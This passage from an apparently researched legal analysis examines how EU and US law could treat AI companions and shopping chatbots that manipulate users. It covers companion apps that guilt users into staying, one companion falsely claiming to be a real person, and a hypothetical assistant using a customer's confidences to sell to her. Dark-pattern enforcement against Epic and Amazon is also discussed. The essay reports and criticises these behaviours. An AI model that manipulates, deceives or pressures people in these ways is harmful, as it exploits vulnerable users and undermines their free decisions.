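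In a second experiment, with 1,160 people, the promise of "one more thing" worked as well after five minutes of chat as after fifteen. Another 1,137 people read a short exchange and rated the app. The needy and coercive replies made them more inclined to stop using it and to think the company should be liable. The promise had no significant effect on either, although people rated it as more manipulative than a neutral goodbye. It is also the tactic that works best, so a company has little commercial reason to give it up.

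The experiments have limits that matter for the law. The participants were paid, and the researchers told them when to say goodbye, so they weren't leaving for reasons of their own. Each talked to the companion only once, and guilt might work better on someone who has confided in the same companion every night for a year. The study didn't cover teenagers or measure whether anyone bought or renewed anything. The test of the apps shows what they wrote, but not whether their makers intended the tactics or whether they emerged from training.

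### Would the farewells be unlawful?

An EU authority would first have to identify a transactional decision. If a court accepted that staying in a chat counts as one, the study would be good evidence that the replies changed what people did.

Proving aggression would be harder. The promise of "one more thing" had the largest effect on how long people stayed, but it applies hardly any pressure, and *Compass Banca* suggests that arousing someone's curiosity is not enough. The plea "I exist solely for you" looks most like undue influence, since it is much closer to the courier who fears a bad evaluation. But it had the smallest effect, keeping people only about 26 seconds longer than a neutral goodbye, and a court might well doubt that this significantly impairs the average consumer's freedom to leave.

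Annex I doesn't close this gap. It prohibits traders from telling consumers that the trader's job or livelihood is at risk unless they buy, but the companion has no job or livelihood, and it asks for the user's time rather than a purchase. Annex I also prohibits creating the impression that consumers cannot leave the premises until they sign a contract, but few users of a role-play app would believe that a chatbot had physically taken them by the arm.

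An authority would have a stronger case if it focused on the people who use these apps most. Companies market companions for emotional support, so a court could apply the targeted-group test and consider the average lonely user instead of the average adult. The case would also be stronger if a companion begged a user not to cancel a paid subscription, rather than not to end a chat. Cancelling is clearly a transactional decision, and paying for another month is a more serious consequence than chatting for another minute.

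Under the US test, the FTC would struggle to show substantial injury from the farewells that the study tested. Eighty seconds is trivial for one person, though it adds up to more than 22,000 hours across a million goodbyes. The FTC would still have to persuade a court to treat lost time like lost money. The company would argue that users can close the app, as nearly all of them soon do, and that companionship has benefits. De Freitas and colleagues cite their own earlier research, in which companions reduced loneliness, but Flourish offers companionship without pleading with users to stay.

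The FTC's case would be stronger if the tactics led to unwanted payments or a serious risk to health. Its actions against companies whose interfaces charged people without their consent fit the unfairness test more easily, because bank statements show the loss.

### The FTC's inquiry and action by the states

In September 2025 the FTC opened an inquiry into companion chatbots, sending orders to Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta Platforms, OpenAI, Snap and X.AI (Lennett, 2025, *FTC Opens Inquiry Into AI Chatbots and Their Impact on Children*). It issued them under Section 6(b) of the FTC Act, which lets the agency demand information for a study without accusing anyone of breaking the law. The FTC's *Order to File a Special Report* requires the companies to explain, among other things, how they make money from user engagement, enforce age limits and test their products. The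 answers could show whether companies know about the tactics described in the farewell study and profit from them, which that study could not establish.

The law firm DLA Piper (2025) warned when the study began that the FTC often takes years to publish a report on such studies. The report was still forthcoming in June 2026, according to *US FTC's study on chatbot industry could shape future legislation, Ferguson says* (Miller and Swift, 2026). Ferguson, the FTC's chair, said the report could give lawmakers empirical evidence in a debate that has relied heavily on anecdotes, and signalled that the agency would be cautious about enforcement at first. No report seems to have appeared since.

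The inquiry concentrates on children and teenagers. In February 2026, Senators Scott and Gillibrand (2026) asked the FTC to look at older adults as well. Their letter describes a Mr Wongbandue, who had trouble focusing after a stroke. An AI companion repeatedly told him it was a real person and gave him a false address where they could meet. US deception law covers that lie quite easily. His case also shows why a rule based only on age would miss some of the people most at risk, since it was the stroke that made him susceptible.

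In autumn 2026 the FTC opened a separate, broader investigation that is not specifically about companions. Curi (2026) reported in *Scoop* in October that the agency had demanded documents from OpenAI and Anthropic about recent safety incidents and harm to consumers.

The states have moved faster than the FTC. State attorneys general were already investigating chatbot companies when the FTC began its study, according to Ticong's *FTC Presses Meta, OpenAI, Others on Kids' AI Chatbot Exposure*. In January 2026 Kentucky's attorney general sued Character Technologies, which runs Character.ai, over harm to children. State consumer laws often resemble Section 5, so such lawsuits can test in court the arguments that the FTC has so far only studied.

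Some states have also passed laws specifically for AI companions. California's, which took effect in January 2026, requires operators to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts and to remind minors regularly that they are talking to an AI system. Ambrose (2026), in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, counts nearly 100 state bills on chatbot safety and fears they will create a patchwork of rules that burdens companies but does little to protect children. Ambrose favours parental controls and safeguards against documented harms over age checks and bans.

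Reminding users that a companion is artificial wouldn't necessarily stop the pressure that De Freitas and colleagues measured. Their participants knew they were talking to an AI companion, and many still politely said goodbye to it.

### Emotional dependency and the proposed KIDS Act

The European Commission proposed the EU KIDS Act on 17 September 2026. Roeingh (2026), in *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?*, explains that Article 14 of the Act would cover AI companions and general conversational chatbots that minors can use. Providers would have to avoid simulating relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies". They would also have to assess the risks before releasing a system and, unless they are very small firms, monitor it afterwards. Social networks and games would not be allowed to switch such chatbots on automatically or encourage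 minors to use them.

This would change what a regulator has to prove. Under Article 8 of the UCPD, an authority must show that conduct is likely to produce a particular decision, whereas under the KIDS Act it could look at a pattern over months. Roeingh describes a companion that tells a lonely child it missed them and promises always to be there. No single message seems harmful, but together they may lead the child to rely on the companion instead of other people.

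It is hard to say when attachment becomes dependency, since comforting a lonely teenager is also what makes a companion useful. Roeingh sees a grey area where a companion acts upset when the child leaves, presents itself as irreplaceable or draws the child away from human relationships. Several of the farewells in the study would clearly fall in this grey area. Roeingh also notes that Article 14 does not expressly address how companies train their models, although training can make a chatbot agreeable and affectionate without anyone designing a "friend".

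The proposal would also bar chatbots, by default, from using what a minor told them in earlier conversations, except where safety requires it. Without a record of a child's suicidal thoughts from one day, a chatbot could miss the danger the next. Mara is an adult, so the rule would not help her. If she were 16, it might prevent the assistant from bringing up her confidences at all, provided that a retailer's assistant counts as a general conversational chatbot.

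### Article 17 of the proposed Digital Fairness Act

The proposed DFA would also protect adults. Its Article 17 concerns features that encourage compulsive or excessive use. Domínguez de Olazábal lists autoplay, endless scrolling, rewards for daily use and certain AI interactions. Eastmoney's *欧盟拟向“成瘾设计”开刀* (2026), a Chinese news report on a leaked draft, describes these AI interactions as involving systems that prolong use by simulating a personal relationship. According to Fernandes and Palumbo's *From Buzzword to Legal Category* (2026), the KIDS Act and the proposed DFA are the first EU legislative texts to use the term "addictive design" in their operative provisions.

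Article 17 would mostly require companies to let users switch such features off. The Commission considered having them off by default for everyone, but rejected this partly because it would disrupt business models and the consumer experience. Domínguez de Olazábal finds that reasoning hard to accept and expects confusing settings that people learn to ignore, as with cookie banners. Among respondents to the Commission's consultation who supported EU action on addictive design, 58% wanted the features to be opt-in.

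An off switch works better for autoplay than for an AI companion's simulated affection, because a film is the same without autoplay, but a companion that stops simulating a relationship is a different product. The users most attached to the companion may also be the least likely to use the switch. Letting users turn off particular behaviour, such as pleas to stay, would be more practical, but it isn't clear that Article 17 would require this.

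The rest of the proposal may matter more for farewells. Its list of banned dark patterns includes repeated attempts to make people reverse a decision, which could cover a companion that pleads more than once. A breach of any of the new digital rules would be unfair without further proof. In some cross-border cases, the Commission could impose fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover, according to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog. Domínguez de Olazábal wants the legislature to clarify that a feature can be unlawful manipulation even if the user could have switched it off. Otherwise, a company might use the switch as a defence.

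### Does "addictive design" need clinical evidence?

The technology policy think tank ITIF (2026), which also published Ambrose's report, calls addictive design a made-up category. Its head of European tech, Patrick Grady, argues that social media addiction is not a recognised disorder, that the Commission confuses addiction with attention, and that it could not cite clinical evidence that the listed features cause addiction. He adds that a test of "compulsive" or "excessive" use could equally cover books and television.

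One reply is that the harm is real whatever doctors call it. *The new EU Digital Fairness Act needs teeth*, a paper from the Brussels think tank EPC, cites research linking each additional daily hour of social media use to a 13% higher risk of depression among adolescents. This is weak support for a rule about AI companions, because the research concerns a different technology and depression may itself lead teenagers to spend more time online.

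Consumer law has never required proof that pressure made someone ill. In *Orange Polska*, the Court did not ask for medical evidence before calling pressure from a courier unlawful. The UCPD protects people's ability to decide for themselves, so the relevant evidence is about decisions. De Freitas and colleagues provide some of this evidence. Their participants stayed longer without enjoying the conversation more, and most of those who kept writing said again that they wanted to go. Someone who can't put down a novel, by contrast, usually enjoys it and wants to keep reading.

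Grady's criticism of the wording is harder to answer. "Excessive" implies a right amount of use, and neither a court nor a company can easily say what that is for an adult who likes talking to a companion for three hours every evening. The legislature could avoid the problem by asking whether a feature keeps people in a service after they have tried to leave. Companies could test for that with their existing conversation records. This test would catch companions that plead with users who say goodbye, but probably not endless scrolling, because users don't signal that they are trying to leave while they scroll.

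## Manipulation as a legal wrong of its own

A court might find that the assistant's messages contained nothing false and put too little pressure on Mara to count as undue influence. The retailer would still have used what she confided to sell her something when she was tired and anxious, which many people would call manipulation. The UCPD does not use that word, while the EU's AI Act and Digital Services Act (DSA) use it without defining it. The proposed DFA would ban manipulative interfaces generally.

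### Hidden influence

*Online Manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as hidden influence that exploits weaknesses in how a person makes decisions. Nearly everyone has some of these weaknesses, such as a tendency to leave default settings alone. Others, such as a gambling habit or a recent bereavement, depend on the individual.

On this account, persuasion is open. The assistant could tell Mara that the subscription costs less than the sleeping pills she buys now, and she could check the prices and decide. Coercion is also open, but it leaves her no acceptable alternative. Deception gives her a false belief. Susser and colleagues treat it as one form of manipulation, because deceived people can't see how someone is influencing them.

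Manipulation doesn't have to involve a lie. Suppose the assistant mentions Mara's worst night just as she hesitates, because the retailer has learned from its data that such reminders work. She believes nothing false and remains free to refuse, but she doesn't know why the assistant mentioned that night at that moment. Hidden influence that neither deceives nor pressures anyone might not be covered by either the rules on misleading practices or those on aggressive ones.

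### Influence that people know about

Suppose the retailer puts a notice above the chat that says, "This assistant uses what you tell it to suggest products you are likely to buy." The assistant could still influence customers who read the notice, although disclosure might seem to solve the problem if manipulation has to be hidden. In *Warning: You Are About to Be Nudged* (Loewenstein and colleagues, 2015), people completed a hypothetical form about end-of-life medical care on which one option was the default. The default still affected their choices after the researchers told them about it.

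Susser and colleagues could answer that Mara knows the retailer's general policy but doesn't notice the influence when it happens. That seems right for a notice she read three weeks ago, but it doesn't work for a guilt trip, which people usually recognise at once and may give in to anyway. In *(Online) Manipulation: Sometimes Hidden, Always Careless*, Klenk (2022) drops the requirement that manipulation be hidden. On Klenk's view, manipulators try to influence people effectively without caring whether the influence helps those people see good reasons for the choice.

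Recital 29 of the AI Act, which explains the Act's bans on manipulation, covers hidden influence and also techniques that people know about but cannot control or resist. A notice about personalisation therefore wouldn't automatically protect the retailer, although one that let customers switch it off would help.

### True advice at a weak moment

Now suppose that everything the assistant writes is true and the subscription helps some people. The assistant offers it to Mara at one in the morning because she is more likely to accept then. A doctor may also wait for the right moment, such as just after a health scare, to talk to a patient about smoking. So choosing a moment when someone will listen can't be manipulation in itself.

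The two cases seem to differ in why the timing works. The doctor expects the patient to take a good reason more seriously than usual, while the retailer may be relying on Mara to think less carefully. Gorin (2014), in *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?*, argues that people can manipulate others even by giving them good reasons, so advice can be manipulative even if it is true.

Sales records could help to distinguish the two cases. Suppose the retailer offers the subscription to 1,000 poor sleepers at noon and to another 1,000 at one in the morning, choosing the groups at random:

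| Time of offer | Subscribe | Cancel within a week | Keep it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noon | 40 | 6 | 34 |
| One in the morning | 90 | 45 | 45 |

The late offer brings in 50 more subscribers but leads to 39 more cancellations. Customers seem to regret most of the extra purchases once they are rested. If nearly all the extra subscribers had kept the product and said it helped, the retailer could argue that people recognise their need for it better at night. That argument would be weaker if cancelling were difficult, because people might then keep a subscription they didn't want.

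### The AI Act's ban on manipulative techniques

Since 2 February 2025, Article 5(1)(a) and (b) of the AI Act have prohibited companies from supplying or using AI systems that manipulate people or exploit their vulnerabilities in certain harmful ways. An authority has to prove that the system used a manipulative technique or exploited a vulnerability, that this materially distorted people's behaviour, and that it caused significant harm or is reasonably likely to.

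Under point (a), the technique must be either subliminal or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive". A subliminal technique works below the level of consciousness, for example by showing an image too briefly for anyone to notice. In its 2025 guidelines on prohibited AI practices, the European Commission gives personalised messages that exploit someone's individual weaknesses as an example of a manipulative technique, and the reminder to Mara fits that description quite well.

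The word "purposefully" is hard to apply if no employee planned the reminder. But the Act covers systems with the objective "or the effect" of distorting behaviour, and under recital 29 an authority need not prove intent to cause significant harm. The guidelines accept that a system may learn manipulative techniques in training, for instance because people rewarded answers that had manipulated them. They are more lenient about hallucinations, particularly where the provider has warned users and built in safeguards. A retailer might therefore avoid this ban even when its system invents a claim that would be misleading under the UCPD.

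The test for material distortion in point (a) is much like the one in the UCPD. Both depend on whether people could still make an informed decision, and the Commission interprets the two laws consistently. But the AI Act isn't limited to buying and selling, so the ban could also apply to a chatbot that manipulates someone into self-harm.

### The AI Act's ban on exploiting vulnerabilities

Point (b) applies where an AI system exploits a vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. The authority doesn't have to identify a manipulative technique, and point (b) doesn't mention an informed decision. The authority must still show that the system materially distorted the person's behaviour or was meant to.

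Two of the Commission's examples resemble Mara's case. In one, a therapeutic chatbot exploits the limited intellectual capacities of people with mental disabilities to sell them expensive medical products. In the other, a company uses an algorithm to advertise predatory financial products to people in poor areas who are in serious financial trouble.

Mara's situation fits less well, because a few weeks of bad sleep are probably not a disability. The guidelines accept that an economic situation can be temporary and mention over-indebtedness and unemployment, but worrying about money is less specific than being in debt. The Commission also excludes states that anyone may experience regardless of social or economic position, such as loneliness, although a company that exploits them may breach point (a).

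### Significant harm and lawful persuasion

Both bans require significant harm, which can be physical, psychological or financial. According to the guidelines, authorities should consider how severe the harm is, how long it lasts, whether it is reversible, how many people it affects and how vulnerable they are. Under point (a), the harm may fall on a group, but point (b) mentions only the person influenced or "another person". An authority that wanted to add up many small losses would therefore do better with point (a).

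Under the guidelines, lawful persuasion may appeal to emotions as well as reason, but it should be open about its aims, give accurate and relevant information, and leave people able to judge for themselves. Personalised recommendations can meet this standard if the seller explains how they work and customers can control them. Mara's assistant does badly on both counts, because it hides the supplier's payment and gives her no reason to expect that it will use what she confided to sell to her.

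Under Recital 29, common and legitimate commercial practices, such as advertising, are not in themselves harmful manipulation if they comply with the law. This helps honest advertisers, but a retailer can't rely on it until a court has decided whether its sales practices complied with the UCPD.

Manipulation wrongs people even when it does them little harm, so some critics consider the harm requirement a serious flaw. But violations of Article 5 carry the AI Act's highest fines, up to 35 million euros or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. It is reasonable to reserve such fines for serious cases, provided another law deals with the less serious ones.

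Authorities have been able to impose the fines since 2 August 2025, but by late 2026 none seems to have published a fine or an infringement decision under either ban. One likely reason is that consumer law is easier to use. The Italian authority used it against DeepSeek without having to prove significant harm. The guidelines don't bind courts, so nobody yet knows how much financial harm a judge would require.

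### Article 25 of the Digital Services Act

Article 25(1) of the DSA prohibits online platforms from designing, organising or operating their interfaces in a way that deceives or manipulates users, or otherwise materially distorts or impairs their ability to make free and informed decisions. It doesn't require significant harm. A platform stores information for its users and makes it available to the public, so social networks, app stores and marketplaces are platforms, but a shop that sells only its own stock is not. Most small firms are exempt.

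Article 25(2) then excludes practices "covered by" the UCPD or the EU's data protection law, the GDPR. The UCPD covers nearly everything a trader does to sell to consumers, so on a natural reading the exclusion removes most manipulative selling from Article 25. The legislature presumably wanted to avoid two sets of rules for the same practice. A platform could still breach Article 25 by hiding the button for reporting illegal content, or by manipulating the small businesses that sell through it.

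"Covered by" could also be read more narrowly, to mean only practices that the UCPD prohibits. Article 25 would then apply to manipulative selling that the UCPD allows, but companies would have to work out whether a design breaks the UCPD before they knew whether Article 25 applied. In their brief, Albert, Sax and Helberger call the relationship between the two laws unclear and warn that this undermines enforcement. Still, the Commission has shown that Article 25 is usable. In December 2025 it fined X 120 million euros, partly because the company's paid blue check marks deceived users about which accounts were verified.

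Albert and colleagues also object more broadly that Article 25 and the UCPD both concern the impairment of individual decisions, while a service may wear people down over months without any one decision looking manipulated. They want the EU to ban designs that structurally subordinate users to a company's commercial interests. Such a ban would matter for a companion app that slowly becomes indispensable to its users. Mara made an identifiable decision one night, which can already be examined under existing law.

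### Article 10 of the proposed Digital Fairness Act

The proposed DFA would fill much of the gap that the carve-out leaves. Article 10(1), as quoted by the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, would bar traders from designing, organising or operating an online interface "in a manner that is likely to deceive or manipulate consumers" or to "otherwise materially distort" their economic behaviour. The ban resembles Article 25 of the DSA but would apply to every trader with an online interface, including a shop that sells only its own products.

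The word "otherwise" could cause disputes. A consumer group could argue that manipulation is unlawful under Article 10 as soon as it is likely, without separate proof that it would change what people buy. A trader could answthat "otherwise" makes manipulation just one way of distorting economic behaviour, so the authority must always show a likely effect on purchases or other economic decisions. The first reading would make Article 10 much stronger than the UCPD's general clause. Ströbele Romero (2026) reports in *Wie die EU Verbraucher im Internet schützen will* that the proposal describes dark patterns as interfaces designed to deceive or manipulate consumers, but this description does little to clarify what "manipulate" means.

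Article 10 of the DFA would also affect the DSA. The European Commission says in its memorandum that references to the UCPD in other EU laws would become references to the DFA. The DSA's carve-out would then exclude practices covered by the DFA, including its Article 10, from Article 25 of the DSA. Article 10 might therefore replace Article 25 for most selling on platforms, unless the legislature changes the carve-out. Domínguez de Olazábal also wants the legislature to clarify how the laws interact, since different authorities enforce them.

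### The ten banned dark patterns

Article 10(2) refers to a new part of Annex I with patterns that would be unfair in all circumstances. Dolejš, in *Evropská komise předložila návrh Digital Fairness Act*, reports that the whole list has 62 entries, ten of them dark patterns. Domínguez de Olazábal, Dolejš and The Next Web together describe at least seven, and a shopping assistant could reproduce most of these in words. The examples in the right-hand column are invented.

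| Banned pattern | What a shopping assistant might do |
|---|---|
| False claims of scarcity | Write that only three places are left when there is no limit |
| Fake notifications | Announce that a "sleep report" is ready when it is only an offer |
| Pre-ticked extras | Add a sleep tracker to the order unless the customer objects |
| Complicated ways of refusing | Answer each refusal with another question the customer must deal with |
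| Repeated attempts to reverse a decision | Raise the subscription again on each of the next three nights |
| Presenting refusal as the wrong choice | Ask, "Do you really want another night like the last one?" |
| Making the highlighted option look like the only one | Ask, "Would you like to start tonight or tomorrow?" |

Domínguez de Olazábal welcomes the list because existing law often prohibits the same designs, but regulators have had to prove unfairness through complicated assessments, and the designs have kept spreading. EDRi (2026) had asked for a general ban on emotionally manipulative framing. The entry on refusal covers part of that, but it would not obviously cover a message that plays on someone's fears before they have refused anything.

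Under Article 10(3), the Commission could add patterns to the list without new legislation, which might be useful as sellers discover what chatbots can do. Sibony and colleagues welcome this power and would extend it to the whole of Annex I, including non-digital practices. The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog points to a constitutional difficulty. The EU treaties let the Commission change only the non-essential parts of a law in this way, and a company could argue that an outright ban is an essential part.

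### Is a conversation an "online interface"?

People use a website through buttons, boxes and menus, but a chat interface may have only a text field, with words replacing the buttons. The DSA defines an online interface as any software, including websites and apps. If the term has the same meaning in the DFA, the assistant is clearly an interface or part of one. It is less clear whether the retailer "designs, organises or operates" an interface each time the assistant writes a sentence.

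The retailer would argue that a chat message is content rather than interface design. A false product description on a web page breaches the rules on misleading practices, but people wouldn't normally call it interface design. If every sentence in a chat counted as interface design, Article 10 would overlap almost entirely with those rules. The retailer could add that the Commission wrote separate rules for AI where it wanted them. Dolejš describes two examples, Articles 26 and 27, which would let consumers choose how freely an automated system may conclude contracts for them.

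Those articles are mainly about agents that buy on a consumer's behalf, so they contain little about assistants that sell. The argument about content is stronger, but it applies better to a single sentence than to a repeated pattern. The retailer decides what the assistant remembers, which instructions it receives and whether training rewards it for sales. If the assistant regularly responds to hesitation by bringing up a customer's troubles, that is part of how the retailer designed or operates the software, much like a pop-up that appears whenever someone tries to leave a page.

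An authority could test this by sending the assistant 500 simulated customers who hesitate before buying. If the assistant used what they confided against them in 200 conversations, the behaviour would be hard to dismiss as a stray sentence. If it did so only once, the authority should probably rely on the rules about misleading or aggressive practices. The proposal's Article 29 would also help because, according to Sibony and colleagues, it bans any conduct that undermines compliance with the new digital rules. A retailer might breach it by removing a banned pattern from its website but having its chatbot use the same pattern.

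### Mara's 40 euros a month

Under the AI Act, an authority could make a fair case that the assistant used a manipulative technique on Mara and that she would not otherwise have subscribed, but it would probably fail to show significant harm. She pays 480 euros a year if she never cancels, and much less if she cancels after a month. Even the full amount, though a lot for someone short of money, is a loss she could recover from. The outcome could be different if the assistant had persuaded her to borrow 5,000 euros for a sleep clinic, or to stop taking medicine she needed. The authority might also add up the losses of thousands of customers under point (a), but it would be the first to test whether many small payments amount to significant harm to a group.

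Article 25 of the DSA would help her even less. If the retailer sells only its own products, it isn't an online platform. If it also runs a marketplace, it may be one, but recommending a subscription to a consumer is a commercial practice under the UCPD, so the carve-out very probably applies.

Her best case would be under Article 10 of the proposed DFA, where the size of her loss would matter much less. Domínguez de Olazábal reports that the Commission, in its impact assessment, estimates the proposed measures could prevent 13.7 billion euros of consumer harm a year, including lost time. Much of that harm presumably consists of losses as small as hers. If the assistant had asked whether she really wanted another night like the last one, the authority could start with the entry on presenting refusal as the wrong choice. If it had only mentioned her bad nights, the authority would have to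 show that this was likely to manipulate her, and the comparison between noon and one in the morning would be useful evidence.

But Article 10 is only a proposal. For a purchase made today, an authority that couldn't prove deception or pressure would have to use the UCPD's general clause. It could argue that a seller acting in good faith doesn't use what a customer has confided to overcome her refusal, and that using it this way was likely to distort her decision. The clause sets no minimum loss, so 40 euros would be enough.

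## What enforcement against dark patterns has taught

An authority trying to prove that the assistant distorted Mara's decision would find few AI cases to follow, but many more about ordinary websites and games. In those cases, regulators have had to show that a dark pattern made people buy something, or keep paying for it, when they didn't want to. *Leveraging interdisciplinary methods for evidence collection in enforcement* examines how regulators around the world have investigated such cases, and notes that nobody knows how much scientific research influences their decisions. In the two largest American cases, much of the best evidence came from the companies themselves.

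### Unwanted charges in Fortnite

Epic Games makes Fortnite, a free video game that sells outfits and dances for players' characters. In December 2022 the FTC accused Epic of using dark patterns to charge players for items they hadn't meant to buy. The FTC called the button layout counterintuitive, inconsistent and confusing, and a single press could incur a charge. Some players bought items while trying to wake the game from sleep mode, and others while trying only to look at an item. Children could run up charges without a parent being involved.

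The FTC treated the charges as unfair, which fit the facts. Players had lost money, they could hardly avoid a charge without knowing which button would trigger it, and the confusion didn't benefit consumers or competition.

The FTC cited warnings from Epic's own staff and more than a million complaints to show that the company knew about the problem. It also described how a designer had put the refund option where players would struggle to find it. No player found it in a round of user tests, but when the designer asked whether to move it, a superior was happy to leave it there.

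Epic agreed to pay $245 million for refunds, and the FTC made the order final in March 2023. Because Epic settled, no court weighed the evidence. *Game Developer* reports that Epic suggested it had never intended to mislead players, but good intentions are no defence to a charge of unfairness.

### Joining and leaving Amazon Prime

Amazon Prime, a subscription that includes fast delivery and video streaming, cost $14.99 a month or $139 a year when the FTC sued. According to the FTC's *Amended Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Civil Penalties, Monetary Relief* (2023), Amazon had for years enrolled millions of people in Prime without their knowledge and made it hard for them to cancel.

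Many people joined Amazon Prime by accident on the way to the checkout. Amazon interrupted their shopping with a page that had a large orange button, which at one time read "Get FREE Two-Day Shipping". Pressing it started a free trial that became a paid subscription unless the shopper cancelled. To decline, shoppers had to click a less prominent link saying that they did not want fast, free shipping. The price and the automatic renewal were in small print at the bottom. On phones, a later version showed the price near the top, but a panel covering the lower half of the screen let people enrol without seeing that Prime would renew.

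Amazon called its cancellation process "Iliad", after Homer's long poem about the Trojan War. Joining took one or two clicks, while cancelling took at least six on a computer, over four pages with fifteen options, and at least eight on a phone. The "End Membership" button only started the process. The next pages reminded people of the benefits they would lose and offered other ways to pay. The FTC alleged that Amazon measured Iliad's success by how many cancellations it prevented.

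### Amazon's own experiments

The FTC's strongest evidence was that Amazon had repeatedly tried or considered a clearer design and gone back to the old one. The table follows the FTC's account.

| Year | What Amazon did | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Tested a button offering a "30-day FREE trial", a plain "No Thanks" and a clearer price on a small share of US shoppers | Sign-ups fell, and the Prime division dropped the changes |
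| 2019 | Gave executives a memo stating that "customers sign up without knowing they did" | A senior vice-president allowed only improvements that did not reduce sign-ups |
| 2020 | Introduced a proper button for declining, a visible price and clearer wording across the US in September | Sign-ups fell, and executives decided in December to reverse the changes |
| 2021 | Received a formal demand for information from the FTC in March | Executives met in May, and Amazon decided to make some changes |

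Online companies routinely test designs by showing two versions of a page to similar groups of shoppers and counting what each group does. Because the groups are similar, a difference in what they do probably comes from the page. Authorities rarely get better evidence that a design affects decisions than the results of these tests.

A fall in Prime sign-ups after Amazon reworded a button doesn't prove that the old wording had misled people. "Get FREE Two-Day Shipping" may be a better advertisement than "Start your 30-day FREE trial", and some people who would have liked Prime may have passed over the less appealing button. The FTC therefore needed evidence of what subscribers had understood. Amazon had asked departing members why they were leaving, and some said they never meant to join. In September 2020 it also estimated how many subscribers were unaware of their subscription. The public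 version of the complaint redacts the percentages, so outsiders can't judge how common the problem was.

When asked within the company about dark patterns at sign-up, one of the executives defended them by saying that people who had joined Prime without knowing it would see how good it was and stay. This may be true of some members, but staying is weak evidence of consent if people don't know they are paying. Amazon's staff had noted that customers could go through several billing cycles without using any benefits. The FTC also alleged that some people who started to cancel but didn't finish used no Prime services in the next 30 days.

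### What the judge decided and what Amazon paid

Before the trial, Judge John Chun ruled on the parts of the case that needed no jury. The FTC had relied on the Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act (ROSCA), a 2010 federal law on "negative options", in which a seller treats a customer's silence as agreement to keep paying. Amazon argued that Prime was not a negative option, because people had to click a button to join. According to Goodwin's *FTC Settles with Amazon over Enrollment and Cancellation Processes for Prime Memberships* (2025), the judge disagreed because Amazon kept charging members until they cancelled and automatically turned free trials into paid memberships.

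The judge also found that Amazon had broken ROSCA by collecting people's billing details before disclosing all the terms. MediaPost's *Amazon Violated Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act, Judge Rules* reports that he based this finding on images of Amazon's website. He left the jury to decide whether the disclosures were clear enough and whether cancelling was simple.

The parties settled on 25 September 2025, days into the trial, before the jury could decide. By then the FTC had established only one violation, which concerned the order of the screens and could be proved without psychological evidence or internal memos. Its more serious claim, that Amazon knowingly tricked people, remains an allegation, though an unusually well-documented one. Amazon neither admitted nor denied it in the US District Court for the Western District of Washington's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction,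 Monetary Relief, Civil Penalty Judgment* (2025). Smith's *Amazon to pay $2.5 billion, one of the largest FTC settlements* (2025) quotes the company's statement that it and its executives "have always followed the law".

Amazon agreed to pay a $1 billion civil penalty and $1.5 billion in refunds. The FTC estimated that unwanted enrolment or delayed cancellation had affected 35 million consumers, so the refunds average about $43 each. It also quoted an internal remark that "subscription driving is a bit of a shady world".

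Nobody could ask 35 million people what they were thinking when they clicked, so the order relies on what they did afterwards. People who joined through one of the disputed pages and used no more than three Prime benefits in any 12-month period after joining were to get their fees back automatically, up to $51. Some who had used Prime a little more could submit a claim. If Mara subscribed at one in the morning and never opened the sleep programme, an authority could similarly infer that she hadn't meant to subscribe, although people also buy gym memberships that they fully understand and never use.

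The order also dictates parts of the design. The sign-up button must mention Prime, and the page must show the price and use a word like "renews". Customers must have a clear way to decline and be able to cancel through the same medium they used to join. A disclosure counts as clear only if reasonable consumers would easily notice and understand it, so Amazon must now design its pages partly around the hypothetical consumer used in US deception law.

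### The fate of the "click to cancel" rule

Keller and Heckman's *Amazon to Pay Record $2.5 Billion to Settle FTC Claims* summarises the duties that ROSCA places on anyone selling subscriptions online. The seller must clearly disclose all material terms, get the customer's express consent before charging, and provide a simple way to stop the charges. The FTC can also seek civil penalties, which it usually can't do for a first violation of Section 5 alone. To get them, it must show that the company knew, or should have known, that it was breaking the law, so internal documents can affect how much a company pays.

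ROSCA does not define a "simple" way to cancel. The FTC tried to do so in October 2024 with its "click to cancel" rule, which required leaving a subscription to be at least as easy as joining it. The US Court of Appeals for the Eighth Circuit struck the rule down on procedural grounds on 8 July 2025, less than a week before its main provisions were due to apply. Subscription Insider's *FTC Restarts Negative Option Rulemaking After Click-to-Cancel Vacatur* explains that the FTC had not carried out a preliminary analysis that the FTC Act requires.

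The FTC formally restored its older rule in February 2026. That rule dates from 1973 and covers only plans in which a company sends a product every month and bills customers who don't refuse it, according to Steptoe's *FTC Reopens Negative Option Marketing Rulemaking, Seeks Comments by April 13, 2026* (2026). On 11 March 2026 the FTC restarted the rulemaking with an advance notice, seeking comment on whether to amend the old rule, which parts of the 2024 version to revive and whom to exempt. Gibson Dunn's *FTC Restarts Negative Option Rulemaking After Eighth Circuit Vacatur* (2026) gives 13 April as the deadline. An advance notice comes before any draft text, so a new rule could take years.

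The gap matters less than it might seem. Jones Day's *FTC Revives Click-to-Cancel Rule* (2026) notes that the FTC never stopped enforcing the same principles under Section 5 and ROSCA, and that about 30 states have passed their own laws.

One provision of the 2024 rule would have mattered for chatbots. It barred companies from making customers talk to a representative, human or virtual, to cancel if they had not done so to join. This would have protected someone who subscribed through a web page. It would have done less for Mara, who subscribed in a chat, because the retailer could have sent her back to the assistant that had talked her into it.

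### How much difference a design makes

The Amazon case left open how many people a dark pattern can influence, because the figures stayed secret. *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns* (Luguri and Strahilevitz, 2021) published measurements of this. Its first experiment involved nearly 2,000 American adults who thought they were taking part in a survey about privacy. At the end, the researchers told them they would receive an identity theft protection plan, free for six months and then for a monthly fee, unless they declined it. Nobody actually had to pay.

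Luguri and Strahilevitz randomly divided the participants into three groups, which differed in how hard it was to refuse.

| Group | How people could refuse | Accepted the plan |
|---|---|---|
| Control | A plain choice between "Accept" and "Decline" | 11.3% |
| Mild dark patterns | A recommended "Accept" button or "Other options", then a refusal worded as not wanting to protect one's data, then a request for a reason | 25.8% |
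| Aggressive dark patterns | The same steps, then pages about identity theft that they could not skip for ten seconds each, then a confusingly worded final question | 41.9% |

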